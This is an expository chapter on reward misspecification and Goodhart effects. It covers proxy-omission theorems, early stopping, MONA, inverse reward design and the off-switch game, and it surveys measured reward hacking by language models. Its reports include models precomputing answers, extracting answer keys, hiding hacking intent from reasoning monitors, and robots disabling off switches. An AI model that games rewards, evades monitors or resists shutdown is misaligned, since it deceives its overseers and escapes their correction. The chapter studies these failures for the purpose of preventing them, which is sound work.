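A common error is to omit something the designer cares about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which any such omission eventually does unlimited damage. In its model, which is not an MDP, the state is a list of $L$ attributes, and the designer's utility $U$ rises with each of them. The constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with each attribute, represents limited resources. Each attribute has a lower limit. The agent's proxy utility depends on fewer than $L$ attributes, and the agent keeps changing the state until the proxy reaches its maximum, or grows without limit.

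If this process settles in a final state, every omitted attribute has fallen to its lower limit. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes. This alone may not harm the designer, since the gains in the included attributes may outweigh the losses.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimizing an incomplete proxy is harmful. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the feasible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Then for any level $u$, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and any attribute it omits, there is a threshold such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, complete optimization of the proxy drives utility down to $u$ or lower. The condition on feasible states is also necessary. If it fails, some incomplete proxy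 allows the agent to keep raising the proxy's value while utility repeatedly returns to at least some fixed level.

A small example shows what the condition does. Let $x$ be output and $y$ be safety, both measured relative to today, with $x + y \le 0$ because more of one means less of the other. Suppose that

$$U(x,y) = -e^{-x} - e^{-y}.$$

Each further unit of output adds less utility, and each further unit of safety lost subtracts more. Today's state has a utility of −2, the highest possible. An agent that maximizes output alone pushes safety to its lower limit. Utility falls to about −148 if that limit is −5, and to about −22,000 if it is −10. With $U = x + y$ instead, a unit of output always makes up for a unit of safety, so the same agent does not lower utility however far safety falls. The set of feasible states with $x + y \ge u$ is then unbounded, which violates the theorem's condition.

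The earlier bound $2H\varepsilon$ doesn't apply in the harmful case, because it requires a limit on the error in the reward, and here the error grows with every unit of safety the agent gives up.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a service that recommends content. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy is the sum of only the first two. The squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the service starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16. Maximizing the proxy raises revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each and reduces the other two to zero. The total falls to about 14.1, which is worse than not optimizing at all and well below the best possible 20. The example doesn't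 show the unlimited harm that the theorem describes, because the constraint behaves as the theorem requires only when no attribute is negative, and this limits the loss.

The theorem covers omitted attributes, so it doesn't apply to a proxy that includes every attribute but gives some the wrong weights. It also assumes that the agent optimizes the proxy completely. If the agent can't affect an omitted attribute, or leaves it unchanged, the omission is harmless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this by defining the proxy as the true utility with the omitted attributes held at their starting values, so that any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. They acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent preserve many attributes that nobody has listed.

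## What happens as a proxy is optimised harder

Some policies an agent passes through in training may serve the designer better than the policy that is optimal for the specified reward. For example, with the meter that gives 3 instead of 1 for running a Worn machine, the optimal policy starting from Worn on Wednesday earns the owner only 3.

An agent can optimize less thoroughly by choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{\hat Q^*_h(s,a)/\alpha}$. It acts almost at random when $\alpha$ is large, and takes the highest-valued action more and more reliably as $\alpha$ falls towards 0.

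| $\alpha$ | Total on the meter, from Worn | Owner's earnings, from Worn |
|---|---|---|
| infinite (random) | 3.56 | 1.69 |
| 5 | 5.61 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 7.47 | 3.35 |
| 1 | 8.61 | 3.19 |
| 0.5 | 8.97 | 3.02 |
| 0 (optimal) | 9 | 3 |

The meter's total rises with each row of the table, but the owner's earnings peak and then fall. They fall because an imperfect optimizer sometimes repairs a Worn machine by mistake, and a better one stops doing so. If the machine starts Good, the owner's earnings rise from 3.66 to 8.25, then fall by less than 0.001.

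This rise and fall is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from Goodhart's work on British monetary policy and is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains where the turning point comes from in an MDP. The paper varies how hard an agent optimises in two ways, either by using the rule with $\alpha$ or by adding a bonus for random behaviour to the reward and gradually shrinking the bonus.

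### The turn at the boundary

In this explanation, each policy's occupancy measure is a point in space. These points fill a polytope, a region with flat faces and corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. A policy's value is the sum of its occupancies times the rewards, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and value rises steadily as the policy's point moves in that direction.

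Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between two reward functions after removing the part of each that doesn't affect how policies compare, such as a constant bonus or a shaping reward. The angle is then zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Suppose that, for one day, the owner can run a machine fast, run it carefully, or leave it idle and pay a penalty for a missed order. The meter gives 2, 1 and −3 for these actions, but their true values are 1, 2 and −3. The occupancy measure is the probability of each action, so the polytope is a triangle with one action at each corner. The angle between the two rewards is 21.8 degrees.

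The agent starts by choosing each action with probability 1/3. The meter's average rises fastest when probability shifts from idling to the other two actions, with two thirds going to running fast and one third to running carefully. This shift raises both the meter's average and the owner's until the probability of idling reaches zero. The agent then runs the machine fast with probability 5/9 and carefully with probability 4/9, and the average is 1.56 for the meter and 1.44 for the owner.

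The agent has reached an edge of the triangle and can't go further in the same direction, because probabilities can't be negative. It can now raise the meter's average only by moving along that edge, from careful running to fast running. The meter's average then rises to 2 while the owner's falls to 1.

The same thing happens in larger problems. If the angle between the rewards is below 90 degrees and the agent starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of the steepest path raises both values. The path turns each time it hits a face, and the intended value may fall after a turn. It can start to fall at a given face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. In the triangle, these angles are 21.8 and 10.9 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along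 the steepest path. The angle between the path and the proxy therefore tends to widen, so a fall in the intended value becomes more likely with more optimization.

Their MDPs are discounted and have no last step, so their occupancies are discounted totals of visits. The geometry carries over to a finite horizon because the conditions that define a valid occupancy measure are still linear, so the set is still a polytope, and value is still linear in occupancy. The only differences are that the space has separate dimensions for each step and the corners are deterministic policies that may depend on the step. For the three-day machine starting from Worn, the polytope has five dimensions, one for each combination of day and condition that can occur.

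### How often the intended reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues measured how common the pattern is by generating grids, grids with a cliff, tree-shaped problems and MDPs with random transitions. In each run they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimised each proxy to increasing degrees and recorded the true value. For 19.3% of the 30,400 proxies, the true value fell from an earlier peak.

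That share includes drops of any size, and most were small. It also depends on how the experimenters chose and blended the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a designer's proxy will fail. Still, the effect can occur without a specially built example, and fully optimizing an imperfect proxy is often harmless in these environments.

Proxies at a larger angle to the true reward produced larger drops, with a correlation of 0.29. Agents with a lower discount factor had smaller drops, but the correlation was only 0.07. On the fitted line, the average drop rises from about 0.3% of the range of possible values when the agent ignores the future to 1% when it hardly discounts. The number of states made no clear difference. These percentages come from discounted problems and may differ for problems with a fixed number of steps.

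### Stopping early

If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the intended reward is at most $\theta$, the geometry gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose that the next stretch of the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. An intended reward within $\theta$ of the proxy makes an angle of at most $\varphi + \theta$ with the path. As long as that sum is no more than 90 degrees, the stretch can't lower any reward the designer considers possible. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is $\|\hat r\| \cos\varphi$, where $\|\hat r\|$ is the length of the proxy after the irrelevant part has been removed, so the agent should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

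$$\frac{\hat V^{\pi_{i+1}} - \hat V^{\pi_i}}{\|d^{\pi_{i+1}} - d^{\pi_i}\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|\hat r\|.$$

Since the left side never increases along the steepest path, every later stretch would also be risky for some possible reward. This policy has the best worst case of any on the path. The paper's pseudocode reverses the inequality. As printed, it continues only while the gain is below the threshold, so it would normally stop before the first step.

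In the triangle, the threshold is 1.39. The first stretch gains 3.74 per unit of distance and the second only 0.71, so the agent stops at the edge, where the owner averages 1.44 instead of 1. But if the meter were right, stopping there would give the owner 1.56 instead of 2.

The experiments show the same trade-off. The rule prevented every drop in the true value, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was largest on the grids with a cliff and smallest in random MDPs, where it was about 0.1% or less in half the cases. The loss was also smaller when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

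The guarantee depends on the angle $\theta$. If the real angle is larger than the designer believes, the result can be as bad as without stopping. The designer can estimate the angle with an expensive but reliable way of judging outcomes, such as expert review, and Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure for requesting a better reward estimate whenever the stopping condition is met. The rule also needs occupancy measures, which take a lot of work to estimate in large problems, and the estimates are noisy.

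Language model training uses a looser brake. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score highly on it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

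where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to where it started. Like early stopping, this limits how hard training optimizes the proxy, but choosing $\beta$ does not by itself guarantee that the intended reward won't fall.

### Why the training path decides which errors matter

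Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to roughly follow the steepest path. Policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, adjust the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that the path these methods take also depends on which outputs the model already tends to produce.

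Their analysis covers a model that answers a single prompt, so $H = 1$. The model gives each possible answer $y$ a score and converts the scores into probabilities $\pi(y)$. In the simplest case, where changing one answer's score leaves the other scores alone, training changes the score of $y$ at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(\hat r(y) - \hat V\big),$$

where $\hat V$ is the model's current average reward. An answer gains when it is better than average, but the gain is multiplied by the answer's probability. A very good answer that the model almost never gives barely gains at all.

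For example, suppose a model gives the best answer, worth 1, with probability 0.01, a mediocre answer, worth 0.5, with probability 0.19, and a worthless answer otherwise. Its average reward is 0.105. The mediocre answer's score grows at a rate of $0.19 \times 0.395 \approx 0.075$, more than eight times as fast as the best answer's $0.01 \times 0.895 \approx 0.009$. The model soon gives the mediocre answer most of the time. Shang and colleagues prove that training can stall near such an answer for an arbitrarily long time.

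Suppose that the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average reward is then 0.01, and only the best answer's score rises. This proxy has a large error by the usual measures, but it can lead the model to the best answer sooner than the true reward would. Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial.

Other errors are benign. If an answer's reward is wrong but still below the model's initial average reward, training generally makes the answer less likely. An error also has little effect if the answer's initial probability is low enough, but that threshold shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

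Some errors in the proxy do harm even when its optimal policy is correct. If a bad answer wrongly gets a mediocre reward, the best answer still scores highest on the proxy, but training may spend a long time on the bad one. Analysing only optimal policies would not reveal this problem.

Rewarding partly correct solutions can hold a model back if it is much more likely to produce them than fully correct ones. Shang and colleagues also adjusted the standard test of reward models, which counts how often they rank answers correctly, to give more weight to harmful mistakes. The adjusted test usually predicted the trained model's performance better, though sometimes still poorly. The theory assumes exact gradients and a simplified model, so the experiments with real language models are better evidence that its ideas apply in practice.

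### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Backward induction computes a value for every action, including those nobody has taken, which is why rewiring its meter comes out as optimal for a controller. A policy gradient method reinforces only the actions the agent takes. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people often ignore this difference when reasoning about trained agents.

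Turner claims that agents trained by reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above all else. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He also claims that a reward function is better understood as a schedule of reinforcement than as a statement of how good outcomes are. He later limited both claims to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

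Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever computations led the robot to do that, and those are probably about trash. The robot may later work out that the button causes the reinforcement. But the robot has never been reinforced for pressing the button itself, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. A robot that cares about clearing trash might even avoid the button, since pressing it would turn the robot into one that no longer clears trash.

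Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward, in reply to the objection that it selects for agents that get high reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object in training, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. He also argues that theorems guaranteeing convergence to an optimal policy don't apply, because they require the agent to explore widely, and an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

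In a reply below the essay, Christiano argues that if a system understands the world well, choosing actions because they lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. He adds that incomplete exploration won't prevent this unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice, which he calls an extremely strong condition. Finnveden makes a similar point about human feedback. If a model can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the human will reward, those small advantages add up over training.

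Byrnes answers that training may favour a policy with a slightly lower reward, because training methods often include regularization, a preference for some kinds of solution over others. Ngo points out that an agent may also acquire other goals before training converges.

The disagreement is largely about how often the reward fails to match the task in situations the agent actually meets. If the meter is accurate and the controller never touches it, training does not push the controller towards tampering, as Turner says. But the meter that counts defective parts gives too much reward every day a Worn machine runs. Training on it can teach the controller to stop repairing, whether or not the controller has a concept of reward.

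Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) investigated this question by testing language models. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, is a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output.

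To measure this, the researchers made two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then put both copies in a situation where completing a coding task meant breaking an explicit promise. They used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models sometimes recognize such a statement as a test and answer accordingly.

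The models were checkpoints, or saved versions, from the training of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a run aimed at capabilities and without safety training. With roughly 300 trials per condition, the results were:

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

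A second experiment used documents about coding style. For example, one set claimed that users want loops while the grader wants a more compact notation. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader's claimed preference more, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. There was little or no trend when the documents described conflicting preferences between two other parties.

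These results count against the idea that training leaves a model indifferent to reward. They don't show that the model values reward for its own sake, because a model that pleases the grader to protect some other goal would behave the same way. Turner also wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed models pretrained on text. Such a model may well know what a grader is before it receives any reward. The checkpoints are not the model OpenAI released, and the promise experiment compares only two of them.

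### Measured reward hacking in language models

Earlier work had shown that proxies fail under optimization in trained systems. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found that most of them led to reward hacking. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied language models trained on reward models that had learned from a "gold standard" reward. The gold-standard score followed the curve that Goodhart's law predicts, and the effect was weaker for larger reward models and for those trained on more data.

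By 2025, evaluators were finding reward hacking in released models. METR, which tests the capabilities of AI systems, counted hacks by o3 in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. In one RE-Bench task, which asks for a faster training script, o3 hacked in all 21 runs, for instance by computing the answer in advance and storing it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that o3 hacked more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, but notes that those tasks also used different supporting software and may be harder.

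Those counts come from one model and don't show what causes the behaviour. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something its users don't want. In one, the model has to answer a list of questions, but the file for one of them is empty, and a loose check accepts any answer in the right format. A model games this setting if it makes up an answer without mentioning that the file is empty. In another, one of the tests for a program expects a wrong output, and a model games the setting by writing code that passes that test.

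In all four pairs of open models, the version with more reinforcement learning gamed the settings more often, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in the others, which is consistent with these models' reinforcement learning having relied heavily on mathematics and coding problems. However, some of the earlier models were not capable enough to carry out the hack, so part of the increase reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to game the settings.

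Letting a model reason more before it answers is another way of optimizing harder, after training. All the models tested gamed the settings more overall at high reasoning effort than at low, but in three of six cases the error bars overlapped, and every model had at least one setting where more effort reduced gaming. Letting a model give up on an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

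Other figures suggest that the problem continued through 2026. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects several:

- METR found that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, attempted to hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks.
- Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an AI model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark. The reviewer judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.
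- Anthropic documented 18 separate runs in which Opus 4.6 tried to recover the answer key of a web-browsing benchmark. Two succeeded.

These numbers measure different things, and the second depends on an AI reviewer's judgement, so they can't be combined into a trend. Rogero also describes incidents in which models attacked outside computer systems during evaluations, apparently to do better on them.

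Wang and colleagues argue that hacking gets worse as models become more capable. They attribute hacking to compression, since a single score has to stand for many things people care about, so a sound proof and a fabricated one may receive the same reward. A more capable model is better at finding cases where good and bad work get the same score. The evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed. Rogero's overview covers three results. Cursor found more hacking in more capable models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. More capable models also hacked more on the ImpossibleBench benchmark, except for Anthropic's Claude models. On another benchmark, SpecBench, more capable models hacked less. More capable models may find more hacks but also need them less often.

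### When hacking distorts the measurement

A benchmark score is itself a proxy for what a model can do. METR measures capability with a 50% time horizon, the length of task (in terms of how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 it tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three estimates:

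| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 23 times the lowest. Neither extreme is clearly right, since a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement. It concludes that the model's abilities are not far beyond those of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

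METR finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was easy to see, and says it could be more worried by a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. Training can teach a model to do this. In experiments Rogero cites, researchers monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of hacking. Monitoring helped them find hacks, but when they made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, it became another proxy to optimise, and the model could learn to hide its intentions and keep hacking.

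### Shortening the optimization horizon

Rewiring the meter increases reward only on later days, so an agent that considered only the current day would have no reason to do it. But such a myopic agent would also never repair the machine. In *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose a way to get some of the benefits of both myopic and non-myopic agents.

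MONA replaces the later reward in an action's value with an overseer's judgement, made when the agent acts, of how useful the action will be. If $g_h(s,a)$ is that judgement, the agent maximizes

$$\hat r_h(s,a) + g_h(s,a).$$

Rewards from later steps do not feed back to the current action. The agent can still take the future into account, but only as far as the overseer's judgement does.

On Wednesday, the controller of a Good machine can run it, repair it or rewire its meter. Suppose the overseer correctly forecasts that, from Thursday on, the owner will actually earn 4.75 if the controller runs the machine and 6.5 if it repairs the machine or rewires the meter. Adding Wednesday's reward makes running worth 8.75, rewiring 6.5 and repairing 5.5, so the controller runs the machine. An ordinary agent that maximizes meter readings would rewire, for a total of 20. The controller avoids rewiring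 even if the overseer doesn't recognize it as a hack, because the inflated readings on Thursday and Friday don't affect Wednesday's choice.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three types of setting. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training rewarded the model for writing tests that were easy to pass, while under MONA the program's success did not influence how the model wrote the tests. The second involved loan applications, where ordinary training amplified a bias in the reward. In the third, an agent on a grid could block the camera that monitored it. MONA prevented the multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced. However, the language model tasks had only two steps, and the longer tasks took place on a simple grid.

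MONA does not protect against a hack that is rewarded immediately. With the meter that counts defective parts, running a Worn machine on Thursday earns 3 on the meter, and a correct forecast adds 1 for Friday, for a total of 4. Repairing earns only $-1 + 4 = 3$, so the agent runs the machine, just as it would under ordinary training. It makes the same mistake on Wednesday, when running the machine scores 6 and repairing it scores 5.5.

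MONA also gives up any plan whose value the overseer can't foresee. If the overseer sees no benefit in repairs and gives every action the same approval, the agent behaves like the myopic owner and earns 3 from Worn instead of 5.5, even if its reward for each day is correct. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning could learn from experience that repairs increase the total reward. With MONA, the overseer has to know this already, or find it out and change the approval.

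## Planning when the specified reward is only evidence of intent

So far, every agent has taken the specified reward $\hat r$ as its objective. An agent can instead treat $\hat r$ as evidence of the intended reward $r$. Suppose the controller of the three-day machine knows every intended reward except $w$, the reward for running a Worn machine for a day. The controller thinks $w$ is equally likely to be 1, which would mean most of the output is defective, or 3, which is what the faulty meter from earlier would report.

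### Planning with the average reward

If the agent will never learn anything more about $r$, its uncertainty doesn't make planning any harder. A policy's occupancies don't depend on the reward, so averaging its value over the agent's beliefs about $r$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[V_1^{\pi}(\rho)\big] = \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{s,a} d_h^{\pi}(s,a)\;\mathbb{E}\big[r_h(s,a)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ under the average reward, so the agent can replace its candidate rewards with their average and run ordinary backward induction.

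For the machine, the average of $w$ is 2. Starting from Worn on Wednesday, running the machine every day is worth $2+2+2 = 6$. Repairing it on Wednesday and running it from then on is also worth $-1 + 4 + \tfrac12(4) + \tfrac12(2) = 6$. No policy does better on average. The first plan earns the owner 3 or 9, and the second 5.5 or 6.5, but an agent that maximizes the average is indifferent between them.

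### What a question is worth

Now suppose the controller can ask the owner for $w$ on Wednesday morning, before it acts. If the answer is 1, it repairs the machine and earns 5.5. If the answer is 3, it runs the machine every day and earns 9. The average is $(5.5+9)/2 = 7.25$, compared with 6 without the answer, so the controller should ask if the question costs less than 1.25.

To plan for such possibilities, the agent adds its belief to the state. Let $b(r)$ be the probability that it gives to each candidate reward, and let $b'$ be its belief after its next observation. The optimality equation becomes

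$$V^*_h(s,b) = \max_a \Big[\, \sum_r b(r)\, r_h(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*_{h+1}(s',b') \mid s,a,b\big] \Big].$$

If no information can arrive, $b'$ always equals $b$, and this equation reduces to the one for the average reward. Otherwise an action can be worth taking for what it reveals. For example, suppose the owner reports the machine's true earnings every evening. Running the Worn machine on Wednesday then earns 2 on average and also reveals $w$. A Worn machine on Thursday is worth 3 if $w=1$ and 6 if $w=3$, so running on Wednesday is worth $2 + 4.5 = 6.5$. Repairing is still worth 6, so running is now better than repairing instead of tied with it.

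An agent can also do better by delaying a question. If the machine is Good on Wednesday, the answer matters only if the machine is Worn on Thursday. Suppose asking reduces the return by 0.2. Asking on Wednesday then gives an average return of 9.55, while waiting and asking only if the machine is Worn gives 9.65.

A free and truthful answer never lowers the expected total, because the agent could ignore it. This assumes the agent's beliefs are sound. If the controller thought $w$ was either 2.5 or 3, it would run a Worn machine every day whatever the answer, so it would expect no gain from asking.

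### Inverse reward design

The even odds on $w$ were an assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose deriving the agent's beliefs from the reward that the designer wrote. In inverse reward design, the agent assumes that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and chose a reward that produces good behaviour there. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows under $\hat r$ in the training environment, and let $V^{\hat\pi}$ be its value there under $r$. The probability that a designer who wants $r$ writes $\hat r$ is

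$$P(\hat r \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta V^{\hat\pi}}}{Z(r)},$$

where $Z(r)$ is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards that the designer could have written. A larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer, and $\beta = 0$ means one who chooses at random. Bayes' rule then gives the agent's belief about the intended reward:

$$P(r \mid \hat r) \propto P(\hat r \mid r)\,P(r).$$

Suppose the machine's designer could have specified a reward of either 1 or 3 for running a Worn machine, and chose 3. If the designer had only one-day episodes in mind, both rewards lead the agent to run the machine, so the choice of 3 is not evidence about the intended reward and the agent should keep its even odds.

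If the designer instead had in mind the three-day week starting from Worn, the two numbers lead to different behaviour. Writing 3 makes the agent run the machine every day, which is worth 3 if $w=1$ and 9 if $w=3$. Writing 1 makes it repair on Wednesday, which is worth 5.5 if $w=1$ and 6.5 if $w=3$. With $\beta = 1$, a designer for whom $w=1$ would write 3 with probability $1/(1+e^{2.5}) \approx 0.076$, and one for whom $w=3$ would do so with probability 0.924. An agent that starts from even odds and sees a 3 is therefore 92% sure that $w=3$.

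An agent with a belief about the reward still needs a rule for choosing what to do. Planning on the average reward would discard most of the information in the belief, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case instead. They sample rewards from the agent's belief and choose the behaviour whose lowest value across the sample is highest. With even odds on $w$, running every day could earn as little as 3, while repairing on Wednesday earns at least 5.5, so the cautious controller repairs. If $w$ turns out to be 3, it earns 2.5 less than it could have.

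Worst-case planning depends on constants that ordinary planning can ignore. Adding 10 to every reward in the candidate with $w=1$ leaves that candidate's best policy unchanged, but running every day is now worth 33 or 9, depending on the candidate, and repairing on Wednesday is worth 35.5 or 6.5. The cautious controller would therefore stop repairing. To prevent this, the candidates need a common reference point, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare several. One gives the starting state the same value under every candidate, so an agent with very uncertain rewards tends to stay where it is.

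"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid on which a robot has to reach a target. The training maps contained dirt and grass but no lava. In the test maps, 5% of the squares were lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalize. In the easier versions, the robot could recognize each type of ground directly. In the harder ones, it received 50 numbers for each square and had no indicator for lava.

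Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The training maps had no lava, so a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour there as the designer's reward. The robots therefore treated both rewards as plausible and avoided lava. In another version, two sensors agreed during training but disagreed about lava, and the robots went to a target that both sensors recognized. All methods did worse when the designer's reward relied on a classifier that had to label each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target.

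The same caution would make the robot avoid an unfamiliar square that contained a pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be important.

According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the inference also requires the agent to know which rewards the designer could have written and how an agent would behave under each, and to have a prior over intended rewards. The model of the designer is also questionable. A designer who judges situations one at a time, as many of the experts who wrote rewards for the hungry agent did, could write 3 for a Worn machine without working out that the agent would stop repairing it. The agent's 92% confidence would then be misplaced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out systematic errors of this kind.

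### Cooperation and the off switch

A designer also gives evidence of intent after writing the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016, which models a human and a robot as players in a game. Both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot learns about it from what the human does.

For example, suppose the owner operates the Worn machine himself on Wednesday while the controller watches. He repairs it if $w=1$ and runs it if $w=3$, so the controller knows $w$ by Thursday. The average total is then 7.25, without anyone asking a question. If the machine had been Good, he would have run it in either case, and the controller would have learned nothing about $w$.

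Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply this idea to a robot that can prevent a human from switching it off. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human, but doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and let the human decide. A rational human lets the robot continue if $U$ is positive and otherwise switches it off. Deferring is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, and the gain over the better of the other two options is

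$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(U,0)\big] - \max\big(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\big).$$

This gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ might have either sign. The robot allows the human to switch it off for the same reason the controller asks about $w$. In the machine example, suppose the controller plans to run the Worn machine every day, and switching it off puts the machine on a fixed schedule of repairing on Wednesday and running afterwards. Compared with that schedule, the plan is worth $3 - 5.5 = -2.5$ or $9 - 6.5 = 2.5$. With even odds, deferring gains $\tfrac12(2.5) = 1.25$, the same as asking about $w$.

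Waiting for the human to decide whether to use the off switch helps the robot only if it regards that decision as informative rather than random.

Humans also make mistakes. Suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, and that the controller believes $w=3$ with probability $p$. Deferring is then worth $2.5(p-e)$, carrying out the plan is worth $2.5(2p-1)$, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring is best exactly when

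$$e < \min(p,\,1-p).$$

The controller defers only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 50% confidence, it defers to any owner who errs less than half the time, but at 92.4% confidence, it defers only to an owner who errs less than 7.6% of the time.

This simple condition relies on mistakes in either direction costing the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general one for a belief about $U$ that follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $g$ be the average rate at which the human's chance of approving the action rises with $U$, and let $q$ be the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers if

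$$\sigma^2 g > |\mu|\, q.$$

A robot has more reason to defer to a human when it is less certain what the human wants and when the human has better judgement. It should act alone when it is fairly sure and the human is unreliable. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that uncertainty is necessary for deference if the human is not fully rational.

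Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies would strengthen its incentive to defer but make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average value to the human was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from extra uncertainty was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

### When the agent is confident or wrong

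A robot that learns from a fallible human may eventually become so certain of what the human wants that it considers its own judgment more reliable than the human's, and then it stops deferring. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes this objection to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as a reply to Russell's research group in Berkeley. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the off switch isn't the only source of information, the robot may also have an incentive to disable it, gather information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

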